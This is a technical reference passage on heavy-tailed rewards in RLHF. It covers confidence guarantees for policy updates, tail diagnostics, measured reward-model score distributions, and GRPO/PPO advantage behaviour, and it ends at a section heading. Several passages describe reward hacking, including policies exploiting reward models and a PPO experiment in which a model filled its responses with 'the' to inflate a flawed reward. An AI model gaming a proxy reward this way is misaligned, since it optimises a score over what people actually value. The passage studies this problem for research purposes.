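# Heavy-tailed rewards and the reliability of confidence guarantees in preference-based training

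## What does it mean to guarantee a policy update, and what is a heavy tail?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a separate network learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score, and a language model then learns to produce responses that score well. Developers would like some assurance that the new model produced by each round is no worse than the old one, and several research groups have proposed procedures that provide it with a stated probability of error. Many of these procedures rely on the mean and standard deviation of a sample of scores, both of which can be misleading when a few rare scores are very large. A distribution that produces such scores has, roughly speaking, a heavy tail.

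### From comparisons to a policy update

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF) divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a network that scores each response. Finally, they optimise the language model against those scores by reinforcement learning. In this last step the language model is the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. An action here is a whole response y to a prompt x, and π(y | x) is the probability that policy π produces it. RLHF is now one of several stages of post-training. Labs also train on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, using much the same algorithms without a learned reward model.

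The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r(x, y) is the reward, or score, of response y to prompt x, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. A response that scores 1 point higher than its rival should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points higher should win about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the data.

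The formula uses only differences in score, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change its predictions. It also puts no cap on scores, and the comparisons carry very little information about large gaps. A gap of 10 points already predicts a win 99.995% of the time, and a gap of 20 fits the same choices about equally well.

The score is only a proxy for what people value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) expresses the proxy reward U as the sum of the true utility V and an error X. Training uses U, and nobody observes V and X separately.

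The reinforcement learning step then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts from a dataset and responses from π. The second term is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model that came out of the first step. It is the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over responses that π itself produces, and β sets its strength. The penalty has become less common: Lambert notes that many versions of this code for reasoning tasks turn it off entirely.

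Two widely used algorithms for this step are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Both sample responses, score them, and shift probability towards the responses that did better than expected. The advantage measures "better than expected":

A(x, y) = r(x, y) − b(x)

The baseline b(x) estimates the score the policy usually gets on prompt x. PPO trains an additional network to predict it at each token. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, uses their mean score as the baseline, and divides the difference between each response's score and the baseline by the group's standard deviation.

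Both algorithms usually take between one and four gradient steps on each batch of responses. After the first step, the policy under adjustment is no longer the one that wrote the batch. The algorithms correct for this with the likelihood ratio, also called the importance weight:

ρ(x, y) = π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

Multiplying the score of each response from the old policy by the same ratio, then averaging the results, gives an estimate of how well a new policy would score. Over the old policy's responses the ratio averages exactly 1 (provided the old policy could have produced everything the new one can), but individual ratios can be very large because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the new policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the ratio for the whole response is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. PPO and the usual form of GRPO instead use a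 ratio for each token and remove the incentive to push it outside a narrow band around 1. A later variant, group sequence policy optimisation, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios over the response, which is 1.05 in this example.

Baselines, clipping and KL penalties help keep training stable, but they don't give a probability that the new policy is better than the old one.

### The exact form of a confidence guarantee

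Write J(π) for the expected reward of policy π over the distribution of prompts. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user choose a performance floor and an error probability δ, and required that the algorithm return a policy below the floor with probability at most δ. With the floor set at the old policy's performance, the guarantee is

Pr( J(π_returned) < J(π_old) ) ≤ δ

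The procedure may also decline to update. It then reports that it found no solution and keeps the old policy, which does not count as an error. A procedure that never updates satisfies the guarantee but is useless, so it also matters how often the procedure accepts good updates.

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) gives the general version of this formula as Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where D is the data, a is the algorithm, a(D) is its output, and g measures undesirable behaviour. For a policy update, g(π) is J(π_old) − J(π). The data are the only source of randomness, and the condition determines whether an algorithm is acceptable, not whether an individual policy is. An existing policy has a fixed expected reward, which either falls below the old policy's or does not. The 2015 paper by Thomas and colleagues contains the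 same warning that calling a policy safe describes a belief about it given the data, not a property of the policy itself.

Suppose a lab runs a procedure with δ = 0.05 on 1,000 independent occasions. The lab's training method is poor, so 900 of the candidate policies are worse than the policies they would replace and 100 are better. The procedure accepts 5% of the worse candidates, which is 45, and half of the better ones, which is 50. It makes an error in 4.5% of runs, so the guarantee holds. But 45 of the 95 adopted updates, or 47%, are worse than the policies they replaced. The guarantee therefore does not mean that a given adopted update is 95% likely to be an improvement.

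Statisticians know this mistake from confidence intervals. The usual way to build a guarantee is to compute a lower confidence bound on J(π_new) − J(π_old) from a sample and update only if the bound is above zero. The bound's coverage is how often it lies below the true value over repeated samples. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, treats this long-run coverage as the defining property of a confidence interval. It also reports that a 1999 study of how people read intervals presented a version of the mistake as the correct answer. According to *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, the mistake confuses what one knows before seeing the data, which the 95% describes, with what one knows afterwards. The name "confidence interval" encourages this confusion, and "coverage procedure" would be more accurate,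 according to the article.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that the 95% figure applies only if all the assumptions behind the computation are correct. A t-interval, for example, needs the sample mean to be close to normally distributed. If it isn't, the real coverage differs from the stated coverage, and the printed interval doesn't show the difference. The guarantee also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in the sample. Even a bound with perfect coverage can be vacuous, meaning that it is too wide to support any decision.

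Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, brought this kind of guarantee to language models. They train a separate cost model to score harmfulness, then run a single safety test on the finished candidate using held-out data, which played no part in training or choosing it. They bound the candidate's expected score from the cost model. If that model misjudges some kinds of harm, the bound can have exactly the right coverage and still give no assurance about harm as people would judge it.

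One might therefore make three separate claims about an update: that training ran stably, that the expected learned reward did not fall, and that people are better served. Clipping a likelihood ratio may support the first, and a valid confidence bound on scores supports the second. The third also requires evidence about the error X, which the scores cannot provide.

### A ladder of tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability it gives to values beyond a threshold t, as t grows. The table lists six classes of distribution from lightest to heaviest tail, with a named example of each. The last two columns give the levels, in standard deviations above the mean, that a single draw exceeds with probability one in a thousand and one in a million.

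| Class | Tail beyond t, up to scale | Example | Once in 1,000 | Once in 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded | zero past some cap | uniform | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Sub-Gaussian | falls at least as fast as exp(−t²) | normal | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Sub-exponential | falls at least as fast as exp(−t) | Laplace | 4.4 | 9.3 |
| Sub-Weibull, θ = 1/2 | falls at least as fast as exp(−√t) | Weibull, shape 1/2 | 10 | 42 |
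| Power law, finite variance | falls like t^(−α), α above 2 | Pareto, α = 3 | 9.8 | 114 |
| Power law, infinite variance | falls like t^(−α), α at most 2 | Pareto, α = 1.5 | no standard deviation | no standard deviation |

The sub-Weibull family covers the three middle rungs above the bounded one with a single parameter. In the form that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use, a variable X is sub-Weibull with parameter θ if, for some scale K and every t ≥ 0,

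P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(t/K)^θ)

Setting θ = 2 gives the sub-Gaussian class and θ = 1 the sub-exponential class, while θ below 1 allows heavy tails. The condition only sets an upper limit on the tails, so each class contains every class with a larger θ. A normal variable, for example, also satisfies the condition for θ = 1/2. No power law satisfies it for any θ, however small, so an analysis that assumes sub-Weibull rewards excludes the bottom two rungs.

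The parameter θ is easy to misread because its meaning differs between papers. *Sharper Sub-Weibull Concentrations* (2021) uses θ as above, with smaller values meaning heavier tails. Vladimirova, Girard and colleagues, who proposed the notion, use the reciprocal in *Sub-Weibull distributions* (2019), so their sub-Gaussian case is θ = 1/2 and larger values mean heavier tails.

"Sub-exponential" is worse because it has two nearly opposite meanings. In the table it means a tail no heavier than an exponential one. The Laplace distribution is on that border, and *Exponential tilting of subweibull distributions* (2024) classes it as only "broadly" sub-exponential, since the average of exp(λ|X|) is finite for small λ and infinite for large λ. Kwa and colleagues use "subexponential" for a class of heavy tails where the sum of two independent draws passes a high threshold about twice as often as one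 draw does, because a large sum nearly always comes from one huge draw and an ordinary one.

Even the word "heavy" is used loosely in practice. Thomas and colleagues illustrate their 2015 methods with a gamma distribution of shape 2 and describe its upper tail as heavy. But that tail falls essentially exponentially, so by the table it is sub-exponential and, formally, light.

### Three meanings of heavy-tailed

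Kwa and colleagues adopt the formal definition, under which a distribution is heavy-tailed if e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. This means the tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so the exponential moment E[e^(tX)] is infinite for every positive t. The standard proofs that a sample mean rarely strays far from the true mean rely on this moment being finite, so Zhang and colleagues had to build their bounds without it. A heavy-tailed distribution can still have a finite mean and variance. A Weibull variable with shape 1/2 has both, and its sample mean approaches a normal distribution, though slowly.

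Infinite variance is a much stronger property. Any sample has a finite standard deviation, which software will report, but there is no finite population value for it to estimate. For the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the sample standard deviation keeps growing with the sample size, by roughly a factor of ten for every millionfold increase in data. Sums of such variables approach a non-normal distribution called a stable law, and a handful of the largest draws can account for much of the total.

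People also use "heavy-tailed" for variables that are neither of these. For example, suppose a score equals 1,000 with probability 1 in 10,000 and is 0 otherwise. The score is bounded, so all its moments exist, and by the formal definition its tail is as light as possible. Its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is about 10. But in about 90% of samples of 1,000 draws, the value 1,000, which accounts for the entire mean, never appears, so the sample mean and sample standard deviation are both 0.

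Whether a cap on the values helps depends on the sample size, as *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky, 2010) shows. The paper studies power laws with infinite variance and a cap, such as the sizes of files on a system that allows at most 4 gigabytes, or an insurer's losses when reinsurance limits each claim. What matters is the expected number of samples that would exceed the cap if it were removed. This number is n · P(|H| > M), where n is the sample size, H is the variable without its cap, and M is the cap. If it tends to zero as n grows, the truncation is soft, and sums of the capped variable approach the same non-normal distribution as they would without the cap. If it tends to infinity, the truncation is hard, and the sums approach a normal distribution.

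The soft case follows because the capped and uncapped sums differ only if at least one sample exceeds the cap, which happens with probability at most n · P(|H| > M).

If a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 is capped at one million, a single draw passes the cap with probability one in a billion. In a sample of 10,000, there is at most one chance in 100,000 that the cap makes any difference, so for practical purposes the sample comes from a distribution with infinite variance. If the cap is lowered to 100, about ten of the 10,000 draws hit it, which moves the sums towards normal behaviour. The theorem concerns limits, so it does not strictly apply to a single dataset, but the expected number of draws that hit the cap works well enough as a guide. Whether a tail is heavy in this sense therefore depends on both the distribution and the sample size. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky add that in practice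 one does not observe the cap, and they suggest statistical tests for telling the two regimes apart.

For language models, only this third meaning applies. A reward model takes at most a fixed number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it has finitely many possible inputs and its scores are bounded. The scores therefore cannot have infinite variance in the literal sense, and all their moments, including the exponential ones, are finite. Likelihood ratios are also bounded for responses of limited length, as long as the old policy gives every possible response positive probability.

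That answer is of little use for computing a confidence bound. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10^5000 possible inputs. Nobody knows the highest score among them, and a sample of a few thousand responses may contain nothing close to it. Kwa and colleagues deal with this by calling a distribution "effectively heavy-tailed" if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. Under this definition, theorems about infinite moments are approximations that are good up to some sample size and misleading beyond it. Their own measurements of two open reward models suggested mostly light tails.

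If scores are capped, Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid bound using only the cap and the sample size, with no assumption about the shape of the distribution. But the bound's width is proportional to the cap. For the score that is 1,000 once in 10,000 draws, a sample of 1,000 gives a 95% upper bound about 39 above the sample mean, although the true mean is 0.1.

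## Are the scores that reward models give heavy-tailed?

Whether a bounded score behaves like a heavy-tailed one depends on the sample size and on the policy that generates the responses. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy as a generative model of rewards. The reward function gives each response a fixed score, so for a given prompt all the randomness in the score comes from the policy. The same reward model's scores can therefore be light-tailed for one policy and heavy-tailed for another.

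Most published measurements on ordinary responses find light upper tails. There aren't many of them, and the tools behind them are easy to misread.

### Five ways to examine a tail

A normal probability plot, or Q-Q plot, compares the scores with those that a normal sample of the same size would contain. One sorts the n scores from lowest to highest, subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and plots the i-th result against

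q_i = Φ⁻¹((i − 1/2)/n)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Normal scores lie close to the diagonal, and an upper tail heavier than normal bends the right-hand end above it. An exponential tail bends it too, so the bend alone does not make a distribution heavy-tailed. The plot also stops where the data stop. With 1,000 scores the last point corresponds to 3.3 standard deviations, and with 30,000 it corresponds to only 4.15.

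An exponential probability plot is closer to the formal definition of a heavy tail. It uses the m scores above some threshold, such as the median, and plots the i-th smallest against −log(1 − (i − 1/2)/m), the matching quantile of an exponential distribution. An exponential tail gives a straight line, a lighter tail gives a curve that flattens, and a heavy tail gives a curve whose slope grows without limit. However, the result depends on the top few points. In a perfectly exponential sample, the gap between the two largest values follows the same exponential distribution at every sample size, and it exceeds three times its average in about 5% of samples. One isolated point at the top is therefore weak evidence of a heavy tail, even in a large dataset.

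The Hill estimator produces a number instead of a picture. It assumes that the tail falls like a power law, t^(−α). With the scores sorted from the highest, X₍₁₎, downwards, and k of them chosen as the tail, it is

H = (1/k) · Σ log(X₍ᵢ₎ / X₍ₖ₊₁₎), summed over i = 1, …, k

Under a power law with tail index α, the logarithm of the ratio of a tail value to the threshold has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The Hill estimator H averages k of these logarithms, so 1/H estimates α. Only moments of order below α are finite. An H below 0.5 therefore implies a finite variance, an H from 0.5 up to 1 implies a finite mean but an infinite variance, and an H of 1 or more implies that both are infinite.

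The user has to choose k. A small k keeps the estimate within the extreme tail, which reduces bias, but it leaves few values to average, so the standard error, roughly H/√k, is larger. Analysts usually plot H against k and look for a flat stretch. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) set k to the square root of the sample size. They warn that the estimate can be very noisy below about 50 samples and that distributions with several peaks can distort it. With 50 samples, their rule keeps 7 values, and the standard error is about 38% of the estimate.

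The Hill estimator also gives a positive estimate for data without a power-law tail. In a very large sample from a standard normal distribution, the top 5% of values have a Hill value of about 0.21, which suggests an α near 5. Adding 10 to every value lowers the Hill value to about 0.035, which suggests an α near 29. Bradley-Terry training does not determine the additive constant in a model's scores, so two reward models could encode identical preferences and still produce estimates this different.

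A more flexible method fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed a threshold. Its shape parameter ξ equals 1/α for a power law, 0 for an exponential tail, and a negative number for a tail that ends at a fixed point. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, applied it to a toxicity classifier's scores for text from four language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and a goodness-of-fit test raised no objection. With 30,000 prompts the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. Zhou derives the number of values above the threshold that each sample needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δξ at the 5% level:

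n ≥ 15.7 · (1 + ξ)² / (Δξ)²

For ξ near zero and a difference of 0.1, this is 1,570 values. If the threshold keeps the top 5%, getting that many values takes about 31,400 scores from each model. The result can also depend on the threshold. At one of five thresholds, a pair of models passed every check except the one for stability across neighbouring thresholds, so an analyst who tried only that threshold would have reported a difference in tail shape.

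The scale of the scores can also affect whether they look heavy-tailed. The raw toxicity probabilities gave ξ between 0.9 and 1.2. After Zhou replaced each probability p with log(p/(1 − p)) and raised the threshold, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0. Zhou concludes that the heavy tail was an artefact of the upper limit on probabilities. That is reasonable for the classifier's internal score, but changing the scale doesn't make the mean probability easier to bound. In the pilot, the average toxicity was 0.0027 and the worst tenth of completions averaged 0.0206, so that tenth accounted for about three quarters of the mean.

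The last diagnostic is the empirical moment generating function, M(t) = (1/n) · Σ exp(t·zᵢ), where the zᵢ are standardised scores. The population version is exp(t²/2) for a normal distribution and infinite at every positive t for a heavy-tailed one, but the sample version is always finite. As t grows, the largest score, z_max, dominates the sum, and log M(t) approaches the straight line t·z_max − log n whatever the distribution. For normal data, values near t contribute most to the average, and a sample of 10,000 usually contains none beyond 4 standard deviations, so the curve is uninformative past a t of about 4. If the curve climbs faster than the normal one before that point, it shows only that the tail is heavier than normal.

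### The 2024 measurements

Kwa and colleagues applied the two probability plots and the Hill estimator to a reward model built on Pythia 1.4B and to Starling 7B-alpha. Both models are now old and small, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but few later papers report as direct a test.

The reward models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal. Starling's had a slight right skew and a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the exponential plot contained an outlier that could point to a heavy tail. The Hill estimate appeared to be about 0.20 in part of the plot and fluctuated elsewhere.

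If the Hill estimate of 0.20 were exact, α would be 5. Starling's scores on random tokens would then be formally heavy-tailed, with an infinite fifth moment and infinite exponential moments. Their variance would still be finite, as would their fourth moment, which controls how quickly a sample variance converges. Even this probably reads too much into the estimate, because normal data can produce nearly the same value. Kwa and colleagues also considered the estimate consistent with a light tail.

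The results were clearer on ordinary text. Llama 7B-chat generated 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and Starling scored them. The scores were left-skewed but otherwise close to normal, the exponential plot bent downwards, and the Hill estimates did not converge. Kwa and colleagues considered this test more relevant because a chat model is a more realistic starting policy than a generator of random tokens.

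However, a kind of response that never appears in a sample of 16,000 could still occur as often as once in about 5,300 draws, at 95% confidence. To look for rarer responses with high scores, Kwa and colleagues ran a search algorithm that changes tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the base model, and Llama would write it with a probability of roughly 10^(−582). The search found nothing enormous, but it covered a tiny part of the space of possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues say that stronger methods might find more.

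### Newer reward models

Few studies have directly tested reward models from 2025 and 2026 for heavy tails. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who had another purpose, such as predicting the best score among N responses, and wanted to know whether scores were normally distributed.

*BEACON* (2025) reports that scores from a Nemotron reward model were reasonably close to normally distributed for both correct and incorrect answers, although the scores for an occasional prompt had a clearly different shape. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) found that the scores for individual prompts formed two overlapping normal distributions in all three reward models it used. Its published histograms show 1,024 responses for each of nine mathematics questions.

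Li, Qian and Mou (2026) examined the upper tail of reward scores in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They sampled 5,000 completions of each of several partly written solutions to competition problems and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2. The middle of each distribution was irregular, but the top 20% closely followed the tail of a normal distribution, with an R² of 0.9957 and 0.9989 in the two main examples. These values are weaker evidence of a normal tail than they seem, because they come from plotting sorted scores against normal quantiles, and two sorted lists correlate strongly whatever the distribution. Even an exactly exponential tail would have an R² of about 0.98. Nine further examples looked similar, but all came from the same small model and set of problems.

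The most recent measurement uses the largest reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, scored 8,192 responses to each of four prompts with Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. They chose the prompts, which ranged from a scripting question to ideas for motivational stories, without looking at the scores. All four distributions were skewed towards a longer lower tail, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. The most skewed had an excess kurtosis of 1.19, compared with 0 for a normal distribution and 3 for a Laplace distribution. The distributions are not normal, but these results do not suggest a heavy upper tail.

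Hsu and colleagues estimated the tail of the scores for each of 500 prompts and report that some tails are light and others heavy, but they define a heavy tail differently. They rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and measure how densely they crowd towards the maximum, so a heavy tail in their sense means that many responses score close to the top. That is nearly the opposite of a rare, enormous score. Their result shows that prompts differ a great deal, but it isn't evidence for heavy tails as this reference defines them.

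Differences between prompts also matter because several of these studies examine one prompt at a time, whereas a confidence guarantee usually concerns an average over prompts as well as responses. Suppose that scores are normal for every prompt, with the same mean but a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of prompts and 10 for the rest. The pooled scores then have an excess kurtosis of about 73. They are still formally sub-Gaussian, but a sample of a few hundred could easily miss most of the variance. Normal-looking scores on four or nine prompts do not rule out such a mixture.

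The focus on the upper tail also suits best-of-N prediction better than a safety guarantee, where the danger lies in the lower tail of the new policy's scores. If the new policy occasionally writes a terrible response and the sample contains none, the sample mean is too high and the update looks safer than it is. The Starling scores on Llama's responses and the four Nemotron distributions all had a longer lower tail than upper tail, but none of these papers estimates how heavy the lower tail is.

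### How the policy changes the tail

The distribution of Starling's scores looked different for random tokens than for Llama's responses. Training can change the distribution too. Zhang and colleagues note that scores from common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but they found a heavier right tail when they trained a policy to exploit a reward model.

A short calculation shows how optimisation can lengthen a tail even without any unusual exploit. The policy that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the reference policy's scores are normal with standard deviation σ, the new scores are also normal with the same spread, and only the mean moves, by σ²/β. But if the upper tail is exponential with scale s, and β is larger than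 s, the new scale is

s / (1 − s/β)

With β = 1.25s, the tail becomes five times as long. As β falls towards s, the length grows until the cap on the scores stops it. Two reward models that look similarly harmless on the old policy's responses can therefore behave quite differently after training. (Whether the penalty still limits the gain in reward when the original tail is heavy is a separate question, which Kwa and colleagues treat in their theorems.)

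Testing an updated policy therefore requires scoring that policy's own responses. A Q-Q plot that shows no heavy tail under the old policy is weak evidence about the new one, particularly after a long training run.

### Why comparisons leave the extremes open

The shape of the far tail may not reflect human preferences at all, because Bradley-Terry training barely constrains it. If Δ is the gap between two scores, one comparison provides σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) units of statistical information about Δ, where σ is now the logistic function. Estimating a gap near 0 with a standard error of one point therefore takes about 4 comparisons, while a gap of 5 takes about 150 and a gap of 10 takes about 22,000.

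If all the recorded comparisons between two responses favour the same one, the training loss −log σ(Δ) keeps falling as the gap Δ between their scores widens, so no finite gap minimises it. The final gap then depends on how long training lasts, how strongly it penalises large weights, and how the network generalises from other responses, none of which measures how much better people think the favoured response is.

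Intermediate responses can reduce the number of comparisons needed to estimate a large gap. With ten successive gaps of 1 point each, about 500 comparisons in total would estimate the full gap of 10 as accurately as 22,000 direct comparisons. This only works if the dataset contains such a chain of responses and the Bradley-Terry formula holds along all of it. A policy under strong optimisation may produce responses unlike any that people compared, and the dataset has no chain that leads to those responses.

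The objective may also affect the middle of the distribution. *Sample, Don't Search* suggests that it causes the two peaks by pushing preferred and rejected responses into separate clusters, but the paper does not test this. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared the scores that different reward models give to single tokens and found striking differences in scale and range. Benchmarks that check whether a model ranks the better of two responses higher cannot show which scale is right, because stretching the top of the scale does not change any ranking.

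### Light-tailed scores and heavy-tailed errors

Even a conclusive finding that scores are light-tailed would not settle whether the errors are. If the true utility V and the error X that make up the proxy reward U are independent, the exponential moments multiply:

E[exp(tU)] = E[exp(tV)] · E[exp(tX)]

If the left side is finite for some positive t, both factors on the right are finite, so neither V nor X can have a heavy upper tail. This is the best argument for inferring light-tailed errors from light-tailed scores, but it requires independence, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge doesn't seem to hold in practice. They also note that U can be light-tailed while V and X are both heavy-tailed, but call this unusual and don't expect it.

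Heavy-tailed errors may be more common than the scores suggest. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains advice that does great harm and has a true utility of −1,000, but the reward model misses the harm and gives it an ordinary score of 0. The error on that response is +1,000, but the scores look normal. In the extreme case, a reward model that gives every response the same score has the lightest possible tail, and its errors are exactly as heavy-tailed as the true utilities.

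Comparing a proxy's average score with that of a better "gold" reward model can hide such errors. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that averages miss disagreement on high-scoring responses, where disagreement affects training most, and compares the two score distributions instead. This is an improvement, but two models can have identical score distributions and still give the high scores to different responses. Estimating the tail of X requires both models' scores for the same responses, and the gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement.

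### Rewards from automatic checkers

Heavy tails are mostly not a concern when a program marks each answer right or wrong. The reward is then 0 or 1, and *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* points out that a single success probability p describes its whole distribution. The variance is p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1/4. With 10,000 independent answers, Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided 95% bound about 1.2 percentage points from the observed success rate.

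Missing rare events also causes much less error here. If a policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain no success, but the missed successes add only 0.0001 to the mean. An equally rare score of 1,000 would add 0.1. The known cap cannot correct for a checker that accepts wrong answers, since the bound applies to whatever the program accepts. The cap also does not carry over unchanged to the advantages used in training, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

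## Do advantages, likelihood ratios and gradients have heavy tails?

A training step multiplies an advantage, which is computed from the rewards, by a likelihood ratio and by the gradient of the response's log-probability. Any of these three factors can add a heavy tail even when the rewards don't have one, and computing the advantage can also remove a heavy tail from the rewards. In GRPO, the advantages cannot be heavy-tailed in any useful sense, because normalisation caps them at a small number. Likelihood ratios for whole responses are often heavy-tailed for practical purposes. Few studies have directly measured gradients in preference-trained language models, and the most careful study of gradients used simulated robots.

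### The cap on group-normalised advantages

For G responses to one prompt with rewards r₁, …, r_G and mean r̄, GRPO computes

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s, where s² = (1/G) · Σ (rⱼ − r̄)²

The advantages in a group sum to 0 and their squares sum to G. Suppose one of them equals a. The other G − 1 then sum to −a, and the squares of any G − 1 numbers with that sum total at least a²/(G − 1). So a² + a²/(G − 1) is at most G, which gives

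|Aᵢ| ≤ √(G − 1)

The cap is 2.65 for a group of 8 and 7.94 for a group of 64, however large the rewards are. Some code uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by G − 1 instead of G. The cap is then (G − 1)/√G, as *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) notes. For a group of 8, that is 2.47.

An outlier therefore does harm by erasing the contrast among the other responses. The table shows a group of four responses before and after the top score rises from 4 to 100. The method in the last column subtracts the mean of the other three scores from each score, without dividing.

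| Rewards | GRPO advantages | Leave-one-out advantages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 100 | −0.60, −0.58, −0.55, 1.73 | −34, −32.67, −31.33, 98 |

Under GRPO, the gap in advantage between the responses that scored 1 and 3 falls from 1.79 to 0.05. The advantage of the response that scored 3 also turns negative, so training now discourages a response it would otherwise have reinforced. The advantages show little except that the fourth response beat the rest, and that ranking is also wrong if the 100 was a mistake by the reward model.

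Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove a general result about adding Δ to one reward in a group of G responses and leaving the others unchanged. As |Δ| grows, the advantage of the altered response tends to √(G − 1) with the sign of Δ, and every other advantage tends to 1/√(G − 1) with the opposite sign. In groups of at least three, the advantages of any two unaltered responses differ by (rᵢ − rₖ)/s, which tends to 0 because s, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, grows in proportion to |Δ|. Replacing the mean with the median would not prevent this, because the outlier would still inflate s.

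They also altered saved scores from a real reward model, changing one score at a time in 5,000 groups of 16 by up to 16 standard deviations. In the comparison they highlight, the group's scale grew 28-fold and only 3.5% of the contrast among the unaltered responses remained. Because they chose the size of the outliers, the test shows how much contrast one outlier can remove, not how often this happens. The theorem applies equally to negative Δ. Several of the reward measurements have longer lower tails, so one very bad response may cause lost contrast more often than one very good response.

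With right-or-wrong rewards, a group routinely reaches the cap, because a lone correct answer always gets an advantage of √(G − 1). Pronesti and colleagues avoid this by replacing rewards with ranks, which keeps advantages between −2 and 2 for any group size. They point out that this doesn't make the update less noisy. In a group of 8 without ties, the mean squared advantage is 1.71 with ranks, compared with 0.875 for GRPO with the sample standard deviation.

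The advantages in each group sum to zero whether the policy is good or bad, so their average cannot show whether a new policy beats the old one. A confidence bound on that average is therefore no help in comparing the policies, even though the advantages have a small, known cap, which usually makes a bound easier to obtain. The comparison requires the original scores, which may have heavy tails.

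### What the division costs, and what happens without it

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what the policy learns. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome. In a synthetic test, the stated probabilities under GRPO were off by 0.24 on average. The error was below 0.01 with PPO, the leave-one-out method, and GRPO without the division. When Qwen3-4B predicted the results of gene-editing experiments, the error was 0.29 for GRPO and at most 0.04 for the others.

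As a policy becomes confident in the likelier outcome, its rewards vary most when the unlikely outcome occurs, because small differences in a low stated probability produce large differences in its logarithm. The division shrinks the rare, large penalties on those occasions. Because those penalties were part of the expected reward, shrinking them made the advantage estimate worse by understating the penalty for overconfidence.

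Methods that skip the division preserve information about the gaps between scores, but the rewards' heavy tail carries over to the advantages. In the table's last column, the gap between the responses that scored 1 and 3 is 2.67 in both groups, but the top advantage rises from 2 to 98 and dominates the update. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that the group-based gradient is a U-statistic, which here means an average over pairs of responses. With 8 responses, one outlier appears in 7 of the 28 pairs. The paper also shows that the method asymptotically matches one that uses each prompt's exact expected score, but one outlier can still dominate a group of 8.

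PPO's critic, a learned baseline network, doesn't cap the advantage either. Kwa and colleagues trained a Pythia 1B model using PPO with unclipped rewards, after adding an artificial heavy-tailed error to the reward based on how often the word "the" appeared. The proxy reward passed one billion as the responses filled up with "the". In GRPO, a reward of one billion in a group of 8 would still produce an advantage of at most 2.65. But GRPO could still train the model to repeat "the", since the response with the most repetitions would have the highest advantage in its group.

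Some PPO implementations standardise advantages over a whole batch. The same proof then gives a cap of √(N − 1) for a batch of N. When N is 4,096, the cap is about 64, which does little to limit the influence of a single response.

### How sequence ratios become heavy-tailed

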